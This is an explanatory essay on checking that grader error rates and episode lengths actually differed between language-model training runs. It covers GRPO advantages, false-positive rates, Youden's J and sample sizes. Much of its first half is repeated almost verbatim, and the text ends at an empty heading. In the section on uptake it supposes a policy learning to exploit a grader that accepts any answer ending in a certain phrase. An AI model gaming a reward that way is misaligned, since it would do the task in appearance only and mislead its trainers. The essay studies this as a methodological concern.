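# Checking that grader reliability and episode length really differed between training runs

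## What a manipulation check is and what it must check in a training experiment

A manipulation check measures whether an experimental factor took the values the experimenter intended, and is separate from the measurement of the experiment's outcome. The practice comes from social psychology, where someone who wants to study anxious people first has to make people anxious, and the attempt may fail. A psychologist who shows one group a frightening film therefore also measures fear.

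Researchers who train language models run experiments of the same form. They train copies of a model under deliberately different conditions, such as a more or less reliable program for marking answers, or room for longer or shorter attempts at a task, and then compare the resulting models. They set the intended difference as a number in a configuration file. They then have to measure whether that difference reached the model during training, because the code between the file and the model, or the model's own behaviour, can keep it from taking effect.

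### How a grader's verdict reaches the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. An episode, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last action or token. The program or model that assigns the reward is the grader, which many papers call the verifier. It might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or run a set of tests on code written for a programming task.

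Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, makes the path from verdict to weights easy to follow. Shao and colleagues introduced it in DeepSeekMath (2024), and DeepSeek later applied group-relative training at larger scale to its reasoning model R1, according to *OR Else* (2026). The policy receives one prompt and produces a group of G episodes, say eight. The grader gives each episode a reward r. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each episode then gets an advantage:

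$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in episodes with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Every token in an episode has the same advantage. According to *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), the division is appealing because it emphasizes differences among answers to the same prompt, which keeps the signal usable even when rewards are rare.

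A grader's mistake can give a wrong answer a larger advantage than a correct answer would get. If two of the eight episodes are correct and earn a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the rewarded episodes get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to training (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). But if all eight answers are wrong and the grader rewards one by mistake, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each correct answer in the first example.

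The formula does not depend on whether a reward was deserved. The policy is updated using the actual rewards in each group, so a configured error rate can affect it only by changing those rewards.

### Why anyone would set these factors on purpose

Grader reliability is how closely rewards match correctness. A grader can reward wrong outputs or reject correct ones, and experimenters need to count these errors separately. Episode length is the number of steps, turns or tokens that an attempt takes. Experimenters usually control it by setting a cap, at which the episode ends whether or not the model has finished.

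Graders in ordinary use have flaws of unknown size. To find out how much grader error training can tolerate before the model gets worse at the task or starts learning the flaw instead, a researcher can add a known amount of error to a reliable grader. This gives a cleaner comparison than looking at separate projects with good and bad graders, which will also differ in many other ways.

The case for varying length is similar. In a longer episode, more actions share a single advantage, so each action is less closely linked to the reward, and the policy has more chances to encounter a flaw. A flaw that does no harm in short episodes might therefore do a lot in long ones, and testing this requires varying both factors in one experiment. Length can also change without anyone assigning it. *OR Else* mentions work on a variant called Dr. GRPO, which found a bias in the optimization that can favour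 longer responses. So episodes may differ in length between two runs with the same cap, or be about the same length despite different caps.

### Assigned, delivered, taken up

In an invented experiment, the grader in the control arm rewards only correct answers. In the other arm, the configuration file sets the grader to also reward 20% of wrong answers. But the programmer has put the random draw in a branch of code that runs only for wrong answers in a certain format, and only 10% of wrong answers have that format. The draw rewards 20% of those, as specified, so the grader rewards only 2% of all wrong answers. After training, both models solve the same share of test problems, and the researcher reports that training tolerates a grader that rewards 20% of wrong answers.

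The experiment does not support that claim, because it compared a rate of zero with a rate of 2%. If the grader's errors are independent, about 83% of groups of eight wrong answers would contain at least one undeserved reward at a rate of 20%, but only about 15% would at 2%. In the remaining groups, all the rewards are zero and the planted flaw has no influence. Counting the rewarded wrong answers from the training run would expose the mistake, because the researcher would find about 200 in 10,000 instead of the expected 2,000. Reading the configuration file would not expose it, and a test of the random draw on its own would pass.

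The 20% in the file is the assigned level, and the 2% in the training episodes is the delivered level. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks*, a paper on experiments in public administration, compares the general problem to a drug trial in which the allocation list is correct but some patients do not take the medicine.

Uptake is the extent to which the policy's behaviour comes to use what the delivered level allows. Suppose the programmer repairs the bug and the flaw is systematic, so that the grader accepts any answer ending in a certain phrase. The policy may learn to end its answers that way, or it may never discover the phrase. This kind of flaw makes the delivered level hard to separate from uptake, because the share of wrong answers that earn a reward rises as the policy uses the phrase more. Similarly, if the cap on episode length rises from ten turns to fifty and no forgotten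 timeout ends episodes sooner, the extra turns are available, but a policy that finishes in eight turns uses none of them.

The distinction matters because it changes what a null result means. If delivery failed, the planned experiment did not take place. If delivery succeeded but uptake was absent, the researcher has learned that the policy did not come to use a flaw within its reach, at least not within that much training. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, gives the same reason for wanting checks. If hurrying or distracting people does not change their verdicts, either how they think does not affect the verdict or the manipulation failed to change how they thought.

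### Where the method comes from

Leon Festinger was already warning in 1953, in one of the first articles on laboratory experiments as a research method, that experimenters can rarely assume in advance that a manipulation will succeed. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, quote him and go on to an early case which shows both the use of a check and the temptation that comes with it. Stanley Schachter wanted to know whether anxious people prefer company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants to expect electric shocks, and the participants then rated their own anxiety. In the follow-up studies the threat did not raise anxiety significantly overall. Schachter regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and a relationship that had not been significant between the assigned groups became significant between the new ones.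 That is worth knowing, but it is a correlation. Chance had decided who heard the threat and had not decided who felt anxious. A researcher who re-sorted training runs by their measured error rates would be in the same position. (Dropping the cases that fail a check carries its own risk of bias, as *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) illustrates.)

The advice to use manipulation checks is old, but psychologists often don't follow it. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from a leading journal in the field. According to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, only about a third had a manipulation check, and many of those checks were a single self-rating question. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From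 Perspectives on Psychological Science* reports that 9% had a pilot test or a check and also cited an earlier validation. *An untested foundation?*, a news release from Chester's own university, Virginia Commonwealth, says about 42% had no evidence of validity at all, while the paper on control says 48% relied on looking plausible. Chester said that the manipulations may well have worked, but that nobody has the evidence to know.

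### Whether asking changes the subject

A fair number of psychologists disagree that their field needs more manipulation checks. Hauser and colleagues object that participants experience a check as one more event in the experiment. They found checks in 204 of 614 empirical articles, and in 180 of those 204 the check was a verbal question at a fixed point in the procedure, which is the kind that worries them most. Their examples are rather convincing. In one study, sorrow lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, but not if the experimenter first asked them to describe their feelings. In another, people who had to rate their anger had a different cardiovascular response to a provocation than people who did not.

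Their most contested example is a failed attempt by many laboratories to replicate the finding that people find cartoons funnier while a pen between the teeth forces them to smile. The replicators had added a video camera to verify that participants held the pen correctly. A later study found the effect without the camera and no effect with it, but the difference between the two conditions was not itself significant, so it is still disputed whether the camera mattered. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* cites some evidence on the other side, from work in which simple factual questions made participants more attentive without weakening the effect being studied.

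How much a manipulation check can affect a language model's training depends on how the researcher does the check. Most of what a training experiment needs is in the logs, which record the prompts, the outputs, the rewards, and the point at which each episode stopped. Reading these records afterwards doesn't affect training, because the weights change through the episodes and their advantages. Hauser and colleagues recommend similarly unobtrusive measures for people, such as reaction times or a recording that starts before the treatment and runs to the end. Checking can still interfere with training in avoidable ways. Logging that slows the environment enough to trigger a timeout would alter the episodes, and a researcher who adjusts the grader halfway through because of what the logs contain has changed the treatment.

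Questioning the model, by contrast, can interfere with the experiment. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the policy in the 20% arm has come to treat the grader as careless, and inserts a question about this into the training episodes. The question becomes part of the context in which the policy acts, and training may reinforce the tokens in the answer. The worry about human participants then applies in full, and may be more serious here because the question could change the model's weights.

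A researcher can avoid this problem by questioning a copy of the model. They save the weights at some point in the run (a checkpoint), load them as a separate model, ask it the questions and then discard it. The original run is unaffected. Psychologists can only approximate this, by running a pilot study on similar people or by adding what Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021) call extra conditions, whose participants serve only to test whether the treatment worked. Those participants are still different people, whereas a copied checkpoint has exactly the training history of the model under study. Copying also removes the problem of when to ask. A check before the outcome measure can contaminate it, and a check afterwards relies on participants remembering a state that may have passed. With saved checkpoints, the researcher can go back to step 200 after the run has finished, and can use a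 fresh copy for each question so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

A copy of the model may still give false answers. Hauser and colleagues point out that a participant who was not scared may report fear because the film was so obviously supposed to be frightening. A model's answer to a leading question deserves at least as much suspicion. The copy's behavior on new tasks in which the flaw is available is better evidence of uptake than its answers.

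### What a passed check licenses

Another objection applies even if measurement does no harm. Harold Sigall and Judson Mills made it in 1998, and Fayant, Sigall and colleagues restate it in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (2017). When an experiment finds an effect and there is no rival explanation, a passed check adds nothing and a failed one does not undo the result. If there is a rival explanation, a passed check does not rule it out, because the treatment may have changed several things and the check measured only one. Sigall and Mills allowed that a check could be informative when the experiment finds no effect, since it may rule out that the treatment was too weak to change anything. Fayant and colleagues doubt even that, because the check may have picked up another variable that moves with the intended one. They also think checks do harm by making people too confident. When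 they surveyed 101 researchers at a conference in 2016, about 78% called a check necessary in a well-designed experiment. Those whose version of a sample study included a passed check were somewhat more confident in its conclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

For training experiments, I'd divide the objection in two. One part, the doubt about null results, is much weaker here. Fayant and colleagues are concerned with checks on inner states, which nobody observes directly. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, contrast such states with physical attributes, like the colour of a word on a screen, which the experimenter changes directly. The share of wrong answers that earned a reward is much more like a physical attribute than an inner state such as anxiety. Establishing which answers were wrong takes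 some work, but the rest is counting. The invented experiment also found no effect and had a treatment that barely happened, which is exactly the case that Sigall and Mills set aside.

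## What a manipulation check is and what it must check in a training experiment

A manipulation check measures, separately from an experiment's outcome, whether an experimental factor took the values the experimenter intended. The practice comes from social psychology, where a researcher who wants to study anxious people must first make people anxious, and may fail. A psychologist who shows one group a frightening film therefore also measures fear.

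Researchers who train language models run experiments in which they train copies of a model under deliberately different conditions and compare the resulting models. For instance, they might use a more or less reliable program to grade the answers, or allow longer or shorter attempts at a task. They set the intended difference as a number in a configuration file, but they have to measure whether it reached the model during training, because both the training code and the model's own behaviour can affect that.

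### How a grader's verdict reaches the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. An episode, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the last action or token. The grader, which many papers call the verifier, is the program or model that assigns the reward. It might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or run a set of tests for a programming task.

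Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, makes the path from verdict to weights easy to follow. Shao and colleagues introduced it in DeepSeekMath (2024), and DeepSeek later applied group-relative training at larger scale to its reasoning model R1, according to *OR Else* (2026). The policy receives one prompt and produces a group of G episodes, say eight. The grader gives each episode a reward r. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Each episode then gets an advantage:

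$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in episodes with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, with every token in an episode sharing the same advantage. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that this normalization is appealing because it emphasizes differences among answers to the same prompt, which keeps the training signal usable even when rewards are rare.

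If two of the eight episodes earn a reward for correct answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the rewarded episodes get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to training (a small constant in the denominator avoids division by zero). Now suppose that all eight answers are wrong and the grader rewards one of them by mistake. The mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the wrongly rewarded answer gets an advantage of 2.65, so training reinforces it more strongly than either correct answer in the first group.

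The formula does not depend on whether the rewarded answer was correct. An error rate set in the configuration can affect the policy only by changing the rewards in particular groups.

### Why anyone would set these factors on purpose

Grader reliability is the extent to which rewards track correctness. A grader can fail by rewarding wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones, and the two need separate counts. Episode length is the number of steps, turns or tokens that an attempt takes. An experimenter can control it by setting a cap, which ends the episode at a maximum length even if the model has not finished.

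Graders in ordinary use may have flaws of unknown size. To find out how much grader error makes a model worse at the task, or makes it learn the flaw instead, a researcher can take a reliable grader and add a known amount of error. This is cleaner than comparing a project that had a good grader with one that had a bad grader, since the two projects will differ in many other ways.

The case for varying length is similar. In a longer episode, more actions share a single advantage, so each action is less closely linked to the reward, and the policy has more chances to stumble on a flaw. A flaw that is harmless in short episodes might do a lot of harm in long ones, and testing this requires varying both grader reliability and episode length in one experiment. Length can also change without anyone setting it. *OR Else* mentions work on a variant called Dr. GRPO, which found that the optimization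 can be biased towards longer responses. Runs may therefore differ in length under the same cap, or have the same length under different caps.

### Assigned, delivered, taken up

In a hypothetical experiment, the grader in the control arm rewards only correct answers, while the grader in the other arm is configured to also reward 20% of wrong answers, chosen at random. But the programmer has put the random draw in a branch of code that runs only for wrong answers in a certain format, and only 10% of wrong answers have that format. The draw rewards 20% of those, so the grader rewards only 2% of all wrong answers. Both models end up solving the same share of test problems, and the researcher reports that training tolerates a grader that rewards 20% of wrong answers.

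The experiment does not support that claim, because it compared a rate of zero with a rate of 2% instead of the intended 20%. If the grader's errors are independent, about 83% of groups of eight wrong answers would contain at least one undeserved reward at a rate of 20%, but only about 15% would at 2%. In the remaining groups, all the rewards are zero and the planted flaw has no influence. Reading the configuration file or testing the random draw on its own would not reveal the mistake. The researcher could find it by counting rewards in the training run, where about 200 of every 10,000 wrong answers would have one instead of the expected 2,000.

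The 20% in the file is the assigned level, and the 2% in the training episodes is the delivered level. *Secondary benefits of manipulation checks*, a paper on experiments in public administration, compares the general problem of treatments that are assigned but not received to medical experiments in which patients do not take the medicine.

Uptake is how much the policy comes to use what the delivered level allows. Suppose the programmer fixes the bug and the flaw is systematic, so that the grader accepts any answer ending in a certain phrase. The policy may start ending its answers that way, or it may never discover the phrase. Delivery and uptake are hard to separate with this kind of flaw, because the share of wrong answers that earn a reward rises as the policy uses the phrase more. Similarly, if the cap on episode length rises from ten turns to fifty and no forgotten timeout ends episodes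 sooner, the extra turns are available, but a policy that finishes in eight turns uses none of them.

A null result means something different depending on whether delivery or uptake failed. If delivery failed, the planned experiment did not take place. If delivery succeeded but uptake was absent, the researcher has learned that the policy did not come to use a flaw within its reach, at least not within that much training. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, gives the same reason for wanting checks. If hurrying or distracting people does not change their verdicts, then either how they think does not affect the verdict or the manipulation failed to change how they thought.

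### Where the method comes from

Leon Festinger was already warning in 1953, in one of the first articles on laboratory experiments as a research method, that experimenters can rarely assume in advance that a manipulation will succeed. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, quote him and go on to an early case which shows both the use of a check and the temptation that comes with it. Stanley Schachter wanted to know whether anxious people prefer company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants to expect electric shocks, and the participants then rated their own anxiety. In some follow-up studies the threat did not raise anxiety significantly overall. Schachter regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were, and a relationship that had not been significant between the assigned groups became significant between the new ones.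 But the new relationship is only a correlation. Chance had decided who heard the threat; it had not decided who felt anxious. A researcher who re-sorted training runs by their measured error rates would be in the same position. (Dropping the cases that fail a check carries its own risk of bias, as *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) illustrates.)

Psychologists have long been advised to check their manipulations, but they often don't. In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2020) coded 348 manipulations from a leading journal of the field. Only about a third came with a manipulation check, and many of those checks were a single question in which participants rated themselves, according to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* Only 9% had a pilot test or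 a check and also cited a validation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*. About 42% came with no evidence of validity, according to *An untested foundation?*, a news release from Chester's own university, Virginia Commonwealth University, while the paper on control puts the share that relied on looking plausible at 48%. Chester said that the manipulations may well have worked, but that the evidence to decide the matter is missing.

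### Whether asking changes the subject

A fair number of psychologists disagree that their field needs more manipulation checks. Hauser and colleagues object that a participant experiences a check as one more event in the experiment. They found checks in 204 of 614 empirical articles, and in 180 of those the check was a verbal question at a fixed point in the procedure, which is the kind that worries them most. They give rather convincing examples of checks changing the results. In one study, sorrow lowered people's ratings of their lives in general, but the effect disappeared if the experimenter first asked them about their feelings. In another, people who had to rate their anger showed a different cardiovascular response to the provocation from people who did not.

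Their most contested example is a joint attempt by several laboratories that failed to replicate the finding that people find cartoons funnier while a pen between the teeth forces them to smile. The replicators had added a video camera to check that participants followed the instructions. A later study found the effect without the camera but not with it, although the difference between the two conditions was not itself significant, so the camera's role is still disputed. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, however, cites work in which simple factual questions made participants more attentive without weakening the effect under study.

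How much of this applies to a language model depends on how the researcher does the checking. Most of what a training experiment needs is in the logs: the prompts, the outputs, the rewards, and the point at which each episode stopped. Reading the logs afterwards doesn't affect training, because the weights are updated from the episodes and their advantages, and reading changes neither. Hauser and colleagues recommend similarly unobtrusive measures for people, such as reaction times or a recording that starts before the treatment and runs to the end. Logging can still alter the episodes if it slows the environment enough to trigger a timeout, and a researcher who adjusts the grader halfway through because of what the logs contain has changed the treatment, but both problems are avoidable.

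However, the worry about human participants applies in full if the researcher questions the model during training. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the policy in the 20% arm has come to treat the grader as careless, and inserts a question about it into the training episodes. The question becomes part of the context in which the policy acts, and training may reinforce the answer. The problem may be worse than with human participants, since the question could leave a trace in the weights.

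Researchers can check a model without affecting its training by questioning a copy. They save the weights at some point in the run (a checkpoint), load them as a separate model, question it and discard it, while the original run continues unchanged. Psychologists can only approximate this by running a pilot study on similar people, or by adding extra conditions whose participants serve only to test whether the treatment worked, as *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* (Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager, 2021) suggests. Those participants are still different people, whereas a copied checkpoint has exactly the same training history as the model under study. Copying also removes the problem of when to ask. With people, a check before the outcome measure can contaminate it, and a check afterwards depends on memory of a state that may have passed. With saved checkpoints, researchers can return to step 200 after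 the run has finished and use a fresh copy for each question, so that no answer affects the next.

Copying the model does not make its answers true. Hauser and colleagues point out that a participant who was not scared by a film may report fear because she has worked out what the experimenter expected. A model's answer to a leading question deserves at least as much suspicion. Recording what the copy does on new tasks where the flaw is available gives better evidence of uptake than asking it.

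### What a passed check licenses

Sigall and Mills (1998) raised a separate objection that applies even if measurement is harmless, and *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates it. If an experiment finds an effect and no rival explanation exists, passing the check adds nothing and failing it does not undo the result. If a rival explanation does exist, passing the check does not rule it out, because the treatment may have changed several things and the check measured only one. Sigall and Mills allowed that a check could be informative when the experiment finds no effect, since it may then rule out a treatment that failed to change what it was meant to change. Fayant and colleagues doubt even that, because the check may have picked up another variable that changes along with the intended one.

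They also think checks do harm by making people too confident. In their 2016 survey of 101 researchers at a conference, about 78% said a well-designed experiment needs a check. Respondents who read a version of a sample study with a passed check were somewhat more confident in its conclusion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The doubt about null results is much weaker in training experiments. Fayant and colleagues are concerned with checks on concepts such as a speaker's likeability, which nobody observes directly. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, contrast psychological attributes with physical ones like the colour of a word on a screen, which the experimenter changes directly. The share of wrong answers that earned a reward is much closer to the colour of a word than to a psychological attribute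 such as anxiety, because it can be counted, although establishing which answers were wrong takes some work. Sigall and Mills also made their exception for exactly the kind of case in the invented experiment, where the treatment barely happened and there was no effect.

The objection to positive results applies here too. Suppose that the bug is fixed, the logged error rate is 20% as intended, and the model in that arm now does worse than the control. The undeserved rewards may have taught it bad habits, or they may have weakened the training signal so that it simply learned more slowly. In a group with two correct answers, for example, one undeserved reward cuts the advantage of each correct answer from 1.73 to 1.29. The check on the error rate passes under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them.

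Fiedler and his co-authors, the strongest defenders of checks, accept this point. They argue that any prediction that "a change in x produces a change in y" presupposes that x changed, so an experiment without a check leaves its premise untested. But they also want checks that rule out unintended effects on other variables, which they call diagnostic. In a year's worth of one journal, 71 of 143 experiments had some kind of check, and very few had a diagnostic one. Fiedler and his co-authors do not ask for a check in every experiment, provided that earlier work has established the treatment. This exception suits films better than software, because any change to the code can introduce a bug. Counting rewards also takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to check every run.

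Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, takes the opposite view, that a passed check does not strengthen a causal explanation and may in practice weaken the test. He wants researchers to ask, among other things, how specific the manipulation was and whether they have tried to cast doubt on the alternatives. This overlaps with Fiedler's view, since a diagnostic check is one way to measure specificity. To explain why one model did worse, either side could ask for the same additional arm, trained with a reliable grader for fewer steps. If the model from that arm falls short of the control by a similar amount, slower learning is enough to explain the result, and the researcher can't yet conclude that the bad grader taught the original model anything.

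## How often the grader is wrong during training

Counting undeserved rewards would have exposed the bug in the invented experiment. To use such counts as a general check, the researcher also has to choose what to divide them by, because some of the obvious totals change when the policy improves, even if the grader stays the same.

### Error rates and the signal they leave

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the grader rewards. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The false-positive share is the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong, so its denominator is all rewarded outputs, while the FPR's is all wrong outputs.

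Youden's J, a measure from statistical decision theory, combines the two rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of zero rewards wrong outputs at the same rate as correct ones, and one with a negative J rewards wrong outputs at a higher rate. A low rate for one kind of error doesn't guarantee a high J. For example, a grader that rewards 90% of all outputs regardless of quality has a false-negative rate of only 10%, but its J is zero.

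"Correct" means whatever the experimenter intends to reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, point out that this is already a choice. If the reward is supposed to require valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. (Reference answers also contain mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

J matters because it determines how much of the difference between correct and wrong outputs survives in the rewards. Let truth be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong output earns a reward with probability FPR, and a correct one with probability 1 − FNR. The difference between those probabilities is J, so

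$$E[\text{reward} \mid \text{truth}] = \text{FPR} + J \times \text{truth}$$

GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the group. If a share c of the group is correct, the expected average is FPR + J × c, and subtracting it leaves J × (truth − c), where truth is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The constant FPR cancels, so adding the same amount to every output's reward doesn't favour any of them. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, J (1 − FPR − FNR) is 0.85. In a group where half the outputs are correct, the correct ones end up 0.425 above the group average in expectation, compared with 0.5 under a perfect grader. This assumes that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the output is correct, which isn't true of errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

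The scaling by J is exact only for versions of the algorithm that stop after subtracting the average, such as Dr. GRPO. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and grader errors change that too. For this case, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the gap between the average advantage of a correct output and that of a wrong one:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

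Here q is the share of all outputs that earn a reward. If the policy gets a prompt right 10% of the time, a perfect grader gives a gap of 3.33. A grader that rejects 20% of correct outputs and makes no other mistakes rewards 8% of all outputs, and the gap is 2.95. A grader that instead rewards 20% of wrong outputs rewards 28% of all outputs, and the gap is 1.78. Both flawed graders have a J of 0.8. On a prompt that the policy gets right 90% of the time, the gap is 1.78 for the grader that rejects correct outputs and 2.95 for the one that rewards wrong outputs. So with ordinary GRPO, false positives shrink the gap more than false negatives do on hard prompts, and less on easy ones, in this approximation, which ignores random variation in small groups.

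### The same grader with a better policy

The table is based on 1,000 episodes and a grader that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Only the number of correct outputs varies.

| | 100 correct | 400 correct | 800 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs rewarded | 95 | 380 | 760 |
| Wrong outputs rewarded | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| All outputs rewarded | 185 | 440 | 780 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
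| J | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False-positive share | 48.6% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

The false-positive share falls from 60/440 to 20/780 as the policy goes from 400 to 800 correct answers, even though the grader is unchanged. A researcher comparing two arms on this number could conclude that their graders differed when one policy had learned faster. The share of all verdicts that are mistaken has the same weakness to a lesser degree, falling from 8% to 6%.

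A real case shows how easily this could mislead. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, to write short Python programs. In two runs, another language model graded each program by predicting whether it would pass its tests, and they also ran the tests to check how often the grader was right. The policy reached a peak score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 when the real tests supplied the reward. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision (one minus the false-positive share).

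The low precision could be a result of the bad policy rather than its cause, because each grader judged the outputs of the policy it had trained, and a worse policy lowers precision by itself. Plesner and colleagues say this and do not conclude that low precision caused the bad policy. False-positive and false-negative rates from the same records would have removed the effect of how many outputs were correct. Both graders would have had to score one shared set of outputs to remove the effect of which outputs each grader judged.

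The false-positive share measures how much of the reward at a given point in training went to wrong outputs. It is still worth reporting as a description of the run, but it is not a valid test of whether the grader had its assigned error rate.

### How many outputs to count

A grader can have a nonzero false-positive rate even if it accepts none of the wrong outputs in a sample. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no acceptances among n independent wrong outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. Sixty wrong outputs with no acceptances are therefore compatible with rates up to about 5%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs, again with no acceptances.

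Comparing two arms takes more. Suppose the researcher wants to tell a rate of 5% from a rate of 15%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A common approximation for the number of wrong outputs needed in each arm is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

and a slightly more careful version gives 140. These have to be wrong outputs. A policy that is right 80% of the time must run 700 episodes to supply them, so the false-positive rate becomes harder to measure just as the policy gets good.

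The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they probably aren't within a GRPO group. Eight attempts at one prompt tend to have answers of the same form, so a grader that mishandles a square root in one is likely to mishandle it in the others. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight attempts at each of 24,998 mathematics prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and scored them with rule-based graders. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56).

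Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of outputs per cluster and ρ is their correlation. For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.53, the factor is 4.71, which raises the number of wrong outputs needed per arm from 140 to about 660. A group of eight carries about as much information as 1.7 independent outputs.

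Part of the 0.53 may come from differences in prompt difficulty rather than from answers having the same form. If the grader errs often on hard prompts and rarely on easy ones, errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt. Xin does not try to separate these explanations. The cause makes no difference to the sample size, because clustered errors carry less information either way. It does matter if the figure is cited as proof that one error in a group makes the next more likely.

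There are other reasons to treat 660 as a rough planning figure. The correlation was close to zero for answers with text units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, and a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.66 overall. The correlation also pools both kinds of error, and it comes from models that were not in training at the time. The factor of 4.71 applies when all eight outputs in a group are wrong. With four wrong, the factor would be about 2.6 and the requirement about 360.

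It takes less work to sample one wrong output from each of 140 different prompts. This gives every prompt equal weight, so if the grader accepts a larger share of wrong answers on hard prompts, the estimate will be lower than the rate per wrong output. Both arms will have about the same bias if they use the same prompts.

### What happens when researchers add random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction that the sign of J determines whether training improves or worsens the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming with GRPO and corrupted the rewards to produce different values of J. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with the boundary at about zero. In their mathematical model, a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as at a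 J of 1.

Real training runs stop, however, and a run that learns more slowly has a lower score if it stops at the same step. At a J of 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The order of the two noisy scores fits the gap formula, since scores this low suggest that the policy got most of its training problems wrong.

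Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, found the same order at much lower error rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and added one kind of grading error at a time. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 48.4% with the clean grader, 47.8% with a false-negative rate of 10%, and 46.8% with a false-positive rate of 10%. J dropped by 0.1 in both noisy conditions. Each figure is the mean of three runs, and the clean runs had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the difference is suggestive at best.

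The damage done at a given J depends heavily on the model, so confirming that J has its assigned value gives little indication of how large an effect to expect. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a standard mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at that value. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, random flips caused losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

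The most detailed results come from Plesner and colleagues, who trained on 374 programming problems, with three tests each and 16 attempts per prompt. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. In their main series, they inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups. The average of two late evaluations was 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with 20% of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30%, and 0.806 with 40%. The 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. They decline to name a tolerable error rate from these results, which is sensible with only 90 validation problems.

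### One flip rate, several treatments

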